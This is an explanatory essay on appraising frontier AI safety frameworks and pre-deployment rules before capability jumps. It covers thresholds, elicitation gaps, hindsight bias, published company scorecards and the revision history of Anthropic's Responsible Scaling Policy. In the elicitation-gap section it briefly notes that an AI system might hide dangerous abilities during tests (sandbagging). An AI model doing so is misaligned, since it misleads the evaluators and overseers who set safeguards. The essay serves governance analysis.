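# Judging AI safety frameworks and pre-deployment rules before a jump in capabilities tests them

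## What safety frameworks and pre-deployment rules are, and what it means to judge them in advance

An AI safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable systems. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and loss of human control over AI. A pre-deployment rule is a legal or voluntary requirement that a developer must meet before releasing a system. Most safety frameworks contain such rules.

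Developers and legislators write these documents for systems whose abilities nobody yet knows. Aviation and nuclear power developed much of their safety practice by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that there is less room to do this with AI, because some harms could be irreversible and new abilities may arrive before the safeguards against them. Somebody therefore has to judge the rules in advance. An advance (ex ante) appraisal is a judgement of a framework or rule made before the capabilities it is meant for exist or are known. A later (ex post) evaluation is a judgement of it made once the outcomes are known. The two can disagree, and it is not obvious which to believe when they do.

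### The parts of a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts of a framework: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. To illustrate how the parts fit together, we can use an invented developer, Larch, which sells an AI model that writes software. Larch's managers worry that criminals could use the model to break into company networks.

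To identify the risk, Larch writes down how the model could lead to the harm. A gang with little skill could rent access to the model, or steal it, and have it carry out the intrusion. To measure the risk, Larch builds 20 practice networks and counts how many the model can enter without human help. Larch's safeguards are filters that block hacking requests and strong protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. For governance, Larch names one person to run the test, another with the authority to stop a release, and an outside auditor to check on both.

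A conditional promise links the measurement to the safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Its worked example is a model that could advise a malicious user well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Larch's experts think serious danger begins when a model can enter 10 of the 20 networks. In its smaller version of the commitment, Larch promises not to release a model that enters six or more, or keep it on ordinary servers, until the filters and the stronger security are working. Six networks is the capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The gap between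 six and ten is the safety margin.

Larch needs the margin because it cannot directly measure whether its model would help novices attack real companies without giving them the model and letting them try. Developers facing this problem mostly use tests that are cheaper and easier than the real task. The Carnegie Endowment explains that a model that fails the easy version would probably fail the hard one. However, passing the easy version doesn't show that a model would pass the hard one. A model that enters no practice network is therefore probably harmless in this respect, but one that enters seven might or might not trouble a real company, and Larch has agreed to treat it as if it would.

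The if-then form also makes political agreement easier. People who expect dangerous abilities within a year can accept the same text as people who think they will never arrive, because the second group expects the rules to require little more than testing.

That may help to explain how fast frameworks spread. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for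 halting development. By then legislators had begun to build on the companies' texts. The European Union's code of practice under its AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both refer to frameworks.

### Three questions for an appraiser

Alaga and colleagues base their rubric for safety frameworks on three criteria, which are effectiveness (whether the framework would work if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can check). They note that these correspond roughly to the outcomes that the Seoul signatories promised. Several groups have since scored published frameworks on similar criteria.

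Effectiveness depends on the evidence behind the design and on how much error the design can tolerate. Someone judging Larch would ask why danger should begin at ten networks rather than five, whether the practice networks resemble real ones, and whether there is a back-up if the filters fail. Safety margins and back-up measures cost money and delay useful products, so adding more is not always better.

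Whether Larch keeps its promise depends partly on whether its managers want to and partly on whether they can. The sales director may be able to overrule the person who can stop a release. Larch may also have promised something that nobody knows how to do. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described making a model reliably refuse harmful requests, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem. If it is still open when a Larch model reaches six networks, keeping the promise means holding back the product for an unknown period. An appraiser can see that difficulty in advance, but it is much harder to predict how the managers will behave when they have a finished product and a competitor is about to release one.

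For assurance, outsiders need to know what Larch promised and whether it kept that promise. If Larch publishes its threshold of six networks but keeps the networks secret, readers cannot tell whether the threshold is demanding or trivial.

A framework can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. The effectiveness question is also about whether a rule would work if it were followed. If Larch quietly skips the test and a gang then steals its model, the theft is evidence about adherence, but it reveals very little about whether the rule would have worked.

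### How a capability jump or gap defeats a rule

Even if an appraiser finds Larch's framework sound on all three counts, it can still fail, because it makes assumptions about how fast models improve and how well tests measure them.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly faster than the trend assessors were using. Larch's last three models entered one, two and three practice networks. Its planners expect the next model to enter four, and think they have two generations left in which to build the filters. The next model enters 14. The test works as intended, and the rule immediately forbids release. But Larch based its safety margin on the assumption that some model would enter between six and ten networks, and none did. It now has a model well past the danger point, running on ordinary servers without filters. Its own engineers may already be using the model,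 since a rule about release does not by itself cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. A jump also makes the rule harder to follow, because the model Larch has promised to hold back is the most valuable product it has ever made.

A capability gap is the difference between what assessors believed a system could do and what it turned out to be able to do. It can exist without a jump in capabilities. Suppose Larch tests a model, sees it enter four networks and releases it. Users later show that it can enter 12, so the gap is eight networks. Larch's rule depended on the test, so it was never triggered, even though every employee followed the framework.

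Part of such a gap is often an elicitation gap, which arises when tests do not draw out abilities the model already had. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it when given different instructions, further training on the task ("fine-tuning"), or better tools. Suppose Larch's testers gave the model plain instructions and no hacking software, and that on the same day skilled testers with proper tools would have got it into nine networks. Five of the eight networks would then be an elicitation gap, and the other three would come from training that Larch carried out after the test. Larch could address the five by using more skilled testers and the three by testing later or repeating the test.

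The Carnegie Endowment recommends giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of a model. METR found that seven of the twelve policies stated an intention to do this. Such effort may not always be enough, because an AI system might conceal dangerous abilities during tests. Stelling and colleagues list this among their concerns, and researchers call it sandbagging. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. A model may pass a test because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data, and Larch would then hold back a product that was safe to sell.

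### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Waiting to see what happens doesn't avoid these difficulties, because harm depends on luck, on what attackers try and on whether anyone followed the rule, as well as on the rule itself. Whether a rule was judged good or bad in advance, and whether or not harm followed, the result has more than one explanation.

| | No serious harm follows | Serious harm follows |
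|---|---|---|
| **Appraisers judged Larch's rule sound** | The rule may have worked. Or no model ever came near six networks, and nothing tested it. | The appraisers may have missed a flaw. Or Larch broke the rule, or an unlikely event beat a good one. |
| **Appraisers judged Larch's rule unsound** | The appraisers may have been too harsh. Or the flaw was real and no criminal happened to exploit it. | The flaw they named probably mattered, unless the harm came by a route they had not considered. |

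Outcomes still provide some evidence about whether a rule is good. Suppose that a good rule leaves a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year and a bad one leaves 20%, and that an appraiser starts out thinking Larch's rule is equally likely to be either. After one quiet year, her probability that the rule is good should rise from 50% to about 55%. After a year with a serious break-in, it should instead fall to about 9%. Harm is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence, though it does not prove the rule was bad. Ten quiet years would raise her probability to about 88%, but only if every year tested the rule equally, and Larch's model will have changed by then.

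Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain when it is fair to use a decision's outcome to judge it. A judge with no better information can use the outcome as a clue to what the decision-maker knew. Outcomes from a series of similar decisions can also improve estimates of the odds, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals its make-up. If the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, the outcome should not affect the judgment.

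Knowing the outcome does change how people judge a decision, as the researchers' experiments showed. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

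The original study tested only twenty students, but its result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and showed each person only one outcome. They found an effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. As before, even people who believed outcomes should not count rated successful decisions higher.

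Hindsight bias affects judgments of how predictable an event was, whereas outcome bias affects judgments of how good a decision was. The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four possible results. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence giving a different result as the true one, so three of these groups had false information. All five groups then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage.

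Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, people who had been told of an outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Believing in an outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed in a British victory gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than did students who believed in a defeat. People could misread old memos in the same way. After a theft at Larch, the one email that mentioned weak servers would look like a clear warning, and people would overlook the forty emails about other concerns.

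Instructions to disregard the result barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. Another 94 tried to guess how uninformed students had answered, and their average rise was 8.7 points.

The evidence for hindsight bias is less secure than for outcome bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reported more than 800 papers on the subject, but Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of .17. FORRT's entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not. These experiments used students and online volunteers, and professional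 assessors working from a file of documents may do better or worse.

Fischhoff describes another study, which he ran with Ruth Beyth. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the events that had not. An assessor's memory of what she expected is therefore poor evidence of what anyone could have expected. A later evaluation is fairer if it relies on dated documents: the framework as it read at the time, and the test results and forecasts already written down.

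## Scoring twelve companies' written frameworks

A published score for a safety framework is a dated assessment made before the framework is tested, so anyone can later compare it with what happened. How useful that comparison would be depends on how the graders arrived at the score.

### The GovAI rubric

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published its grading rubric in 2024, when only four companies had a framework. Alaga and colleagues split their three questions, on effectiveness, adherence and assurance, into seven criteria. For effectiveness, graders judge credibility (how good the evidence is that the framework would keep risk acceptable) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty). For adherence, they judge how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence. For assurance,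 they judge transparency and outside scrutiny. The rubric breaks these criteria into 21 narrower questions, called indicators, such as whether it is clear who has to carry out the framework.

Graders score a framework from A to F on each criterion. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. An F means that almost every part needs work. Since the grade depends on the stakes, an unchanged framework should get lower grades as the company's models become more dangerous. Following best practice doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, a rule that no current list of best practices includes.

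They suggest three ways of using the rubric. The cheapest is a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, though a fixed questionnaire leaves little room for detail. In a Delphi study, experts grade the framework, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then grade again. This takes longer, and participants may come to agree with the most prominent person instead of the best argument. In an audit, the auditors can read confidential documents and interview staff, so they are the best placed to find out whether Larch, the invented developer, pays for the safeguards it describes. But an audit is slow and only works if the company cooperates.

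Robustness is the criterion most relevant to unforeseen abilities. One of its four indicators is the safety margin, which a company can create by acting early or acting strongly. Larch acted early, but its margin didn't help because a single new model jumped past it. If Larch had instead given its three-network model safeguards good enough for a model that enters 15, it would have been prepared for the jump to 14.

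Redundancy means using several complementary methods, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose Larch's filters and a separate monitoring system each miss 10% of hacking requests. If the two systems fail independently, only 1% of requests get past both. However, a new attack technique might defeat both at once.

The other two indicators are stress testing and revision. In stress testing, the company or outsiders look for scenarios that would break the framework. For revision, a company should keep its framework up to date and ideally state the conditions under which it holds and the points at which the company must rewrite it before continuing work. Revision protects better against gradual change than against a jump, because somebody has to notice the new ability and write new rules before the model is in use.

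Alaga and colleagues give no figure for an adequate margin, so the grader has to weigh its cost against the benefit.

They also advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, yet it would average 3.6, between a B and a C, if an A is worth five points and an F zero. For readers who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score on one greatly lowers the result even if the others are high. Later assessors mostly used averages.

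### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed scores of the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. For Anthropic, they used the May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

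A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework never mentions and 10% if it barely acknowledges the point. Partial treatment earns 25%, moderate treatment 50%, substantial detail 75%, excellent treatment 90% and exemplary treatment 100%. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

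Meta's result for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, shows how the scores are combined. Meta got 75% for describing its tolerance in words, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent in each area. It got 10% for attaching probabilities to those outcomes, because it only expressed a hope of quantifying risks better, and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance. The average of these three scores, 28%, counts for four fifths of the result. Meta's process for choosing its tolerance, which scored 0%, counts for the rest. The total is 22%, the highest of the twelve companies.

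Results like this one count toward four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, analysis and evaluation covers tolerances and thresholds, treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
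| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
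| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard. They wanted to compare AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and they say the criteria are aspirational and may be beyond what any developer can do today.

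The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched, on every criterion, the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved. It is meant to answer the objection that nobody could do better. For example, half of the score for oversight of management is for a board committee that oversees risk, where OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver both have 90%. The other half is for an oversight body outside the board, where Anthropic has 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. No company does well on both halves, and the best combined score is Anthropic's 50%. A company that copied the best text for each half would score 83%. Across all 65 criteria, with the usual weights, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

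This is decent evidence that companies could write better frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers. As they point out, a company with less capable models may face little pressure to act on its promises, so it can more easily make ambitious ones. The top scores may also be inflated, because picking the highest of twelve tends to select scores that the graders set too high.

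The ceiling varies between dimensions. In governance it is 75%, while the median is 20%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. This is a problem for handling unforeseen capabilities, because this dimension covers how companies decide what level of capability is too high.

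### Unknown risks and unstated tolerances

The companies scored lowest on finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. SaferAI looked for a commitment to run open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for new kinds of harm instead of checking for known ones, before release. Nine companies scored 0%, Amazon scored 10%, and NVIDIA and the Emirati technology group G42 scored 7% each. OpenAI's original framework promised a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current one does not. For spotting new risks after release, Meta scored 63% and no other company exceeded 25%.

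The overall scores hardly reflect this. SaferAI gives the search for unknown risks, before and after release, only 6.25% of the total weight, so Anthropic and OpenAI could come first and second with 0% for the search before release. How often a company tests its models also matters when capabilities rise quickly. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion because it set intervals in both time and computing power. Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven companies scored 10% or less, and a company that doesn't commit to regular testing could easily miss a jump in capabilities.

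Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Some name a level of harm but give no probability for it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A complete tolerance would look more like the example in SaferAI's glossary, a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Without such a figure, an outsider can't tell whether a safety margin is large enough, because the company hasn't said what the margin should achieve.

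### Risk indicators and control indicators

SaferAI's criteria for thresholds use two terms from ordinary risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk. In AI it is usually a model's score on a test of dangerous ability. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the success rate of attempts to bypass a filter. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the threshold paired with it.

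Larch has only half of such a pair. Its risk indicator is the number of practice networks a model can enter, with a threshold of six. For controls, it has promised "filters" and "stronger security" without saying how good they must be, so a filter that stops half of all hacking requests would satisfy the text. Larch could complete the pair by promising that skilled testers will fail to get help with hacking in at least 99 of every 100 attempts. It would then need to explain why a 99% failure rate is enough for a model that enters six networks, and why the remaining risk is below its tolerance.

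Few companies expressed even one of the two thresholds in numbers. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is an exception. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical control thresholds on safeguards against misuse, but companies did better at describing in words what these safeguards must do. OpenAI scored 75% for saying that its safeguards must resist manipulation, detect harmful use and limit access to trusted users.

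Google DeepMind scored highest on justifying the pairs, with 50%. It explains, for example, why a stolen model with a given ability would be dangerous enough to require a given level of security. No company shows that its pairs keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

Most risk indicators also describe only the model, though risk can rise without any change to the model if attackers become more skilled or if bringing out its hidden abilities takes fewer resources. Google DeepMind scored 50% for monitoring outside changes and Meta 25%, while the other ten scored 10% or less. Those ten companies are poorly prepared to notice a capability gap that opens after release.

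### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans), governance and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of them answered.

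Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table compares the results with those of the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

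| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
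| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The same three companies led both 2025 editions, and no company scored above a D for existential safety in either. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+.

The leaders' overall scores barely changed between winter and summer, although the Future of Life Institute calls the first half of 2026 a turning point in capabilities. The institute keeps its indicators largely the same so that readers can follow each company over time. But a steady score can then mean that a company's precautions have not improved while its models have become more dangerous. GovAI defines the grades with reference to the stakes, so by its definition such a company's grade should have fallen.

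Some of the changes are hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B− after it withdrew a promise to pause development, which one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have liked the rest of the new document, or the grade may have risen because the panel changed, with two members leaving and one joining. If five people grade a domain, replacing one who gives a C with one who gives an A− raises the average by a third of a point, about the difference between a C+ and a B−. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

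xAI's fall also has more than one cause. Reviewers criticised gaps in its testing, but it had also stopped answering the questionnaire, and answering is itself one of the indicators for information sharing.

### Why assessors disagree

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta overall.

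Stelling and colleagues explain this by what each group set out to measure. They assessed only the frameworks, while the other groups also counted safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and traces how each could lead to catastrophe, so it scored 41% for risk modelling, compared with 13% for Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's framework also uses more discretionary language, such as saying the company may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary".

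This explanation is right, but the Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks alone suggest that it is incomplete. In Winter 2025, the Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain, at about the time SaferAI scored them equally. One likely reason is that the Institute's reviewers judged the quality of Meta's promises. They praised Meta's clear thresholds but complained that it had set the trigger for safeguards too high. Two graders can score the same framework differently if one gives credit for having a threshold and the other asks whether it is set at the right level. By Summer 2026, the gap had shrunk to a C against a C−.

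The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Governance mostly covers whether a company will follow its framework and whether outsiders can check, so someone who only wanted to know whether the framework would work if followed could reasonably leave it out. Averaging SaferAI's other three dimensions puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33% to 29%, and moves G42 from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

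Even when assessors agree, their scores may not be independent. The Future of Life Institute has its own panel grade the frameworks domain, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI overlooked a passage or left out an important criterion, both sets of scores could contain the same mistake.

It would help to know how often two graders working separately give the same framework the same score. Alaga and colleagues recommended reporting how much graders differ. SaferAI's researchers instead discussed their scores until little disagreement remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but readers can't tell how much the scores depend on who did the grading.

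### What a score can predict

Under SaferAI's method, a company earns credit for making a commitment, whatever its quality. If Larch raised its threshold from six networks to 15, well past the point where its own experts expect serious danger, it could keep its marks for having a numerical threshold. A company can also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who know little about AI. Stelling and colleagues say that their method cannot detect such failings. To judge quality, they would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards perform, and companies publish little of either.

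The method also assesses only what companies write, so a careless company with a good drafting team will outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for instance, promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document in public, so a low score still indicates that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that detailed promises could expose a company to legal liability, but regard that as part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

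This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of what outsiders can hold a company to, but it does not show that a company with a high score is safer. Stelling and colleagues describe the move from the median to the peer ceiling as a potential safety improvement only on the assumption that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Neither they nor the Future of Life Institute tests that assumption by comparing scores with outcomes.

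Such a test would need far more companies than have published frameworks. With twelve companies, the correlation between score and outcome would have to be about 0.58 or more to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance. A researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Scoring several versions of each company's framework would provide more data, but versions from the same company are not independent.

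Choosing the right outcome would also be hard. Serious harm is rare and depends on how capable a company's models are as well as how careful the company is. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores and also build some of the most capable models. They could easily have more incidents than Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer with the lowest score, even if their frameworks were excellent. They might also detect and report more of their incidents. A fair comparison would have to account for capability and for how hard each company looks for incidents.

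More frequent events would be better outcomes to compare with the scores. A researcher could record whether each company ran its tests on time, whether a model crossed a threshold before anyone noticed, whether the required safeguards were ready by then, and how long they withstood skilled attackers. Much of this information is confidential, so auditors or regulators would have to collect it. To keep hindsight out of the scores, the graders should see only the original text, with the company's name removed.

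Stelling and colleagues propose starting more modestly, by comparing companies' written commitments with their documented behaviour, using case studies, interviews and the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has the oldest policy and so the longest record to examine.

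## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: whether written commitments predict conduct

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In the policy, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Six months later, it announced that it had paused some of its training anyway. Someone using the policy to predict Anthropic's conduct would have expected the promise to last and, after its withdrawal, would not have expected the pauses.

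### The promise from 2023 to 2025

The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of 2023, and the higher levels were for models that could do far more damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

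The table follows that promise through the later versions, using the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Pausing | Defining the next safety level | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | No training or release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will define the tests for the next level by the time it develops models at the current one | Tests at least every three months, using evaluations fixed in advance |
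| **2.0**, October 2024 | Same promise | No change recorded | Tests at least every six months; internal critics and outside experts comment on the results |
| **2.1**, March 2025 | Same promise | Promise dropped; Anthropic will instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | No change recorded |
| **2.2**, May 2025 | Same promise, but ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | No change recorded | No change recorded |
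| **3.0**, February 2026 | Promises to delay only in situations that depend on competitors | No list of controls for future levels; developers should make a strong argument that risk is contained | A Risk Report every three to six months; outside review compulsory only in some cases |
| **3.1 to 3.4**, April to July 2026 | Same, plus a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | New definitions of two thresholds | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |

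Version 1.0 also had a safety margin. Anthropic had to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to show that a model would still be below the danger level at six times its scale, so the next test would come due before the model could become dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it judged that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer.

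That decision followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company had fallen short. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

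These are small failures, and Anthropic reported them itself. But in three of the four cases it responded by changing or clarifying the rule. A three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval between tests, although Anthropic also argued that the old deadline had made its staff test frequently when they should have been improving the tests.

The 2025 revisions were similar. Anthropic removed the promise to define the next level's tests in advance because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It also narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. It reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard just before having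 to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

The promise to hold back dangerous models remained in the policy through all of this. The summary of version 2.2 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats it almost word for word.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that can automate the work of top research teams be able to protect their models against theft by the most capable states. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish what it finds. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

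Anthropic sets out its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It was moderately confident of doing so by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October 2026. The goal was specific enough that missing it would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

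The Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence of the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

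Under the old kind of policy, Larch could not release a model that entered six practice networks until its filters worked. Under the new kind, it could release the model and publish a report on why it thought the benefits were worth the risk. Readers would learn more about Larch's reasoning but would have no fixed limit against which to judge its conduct.

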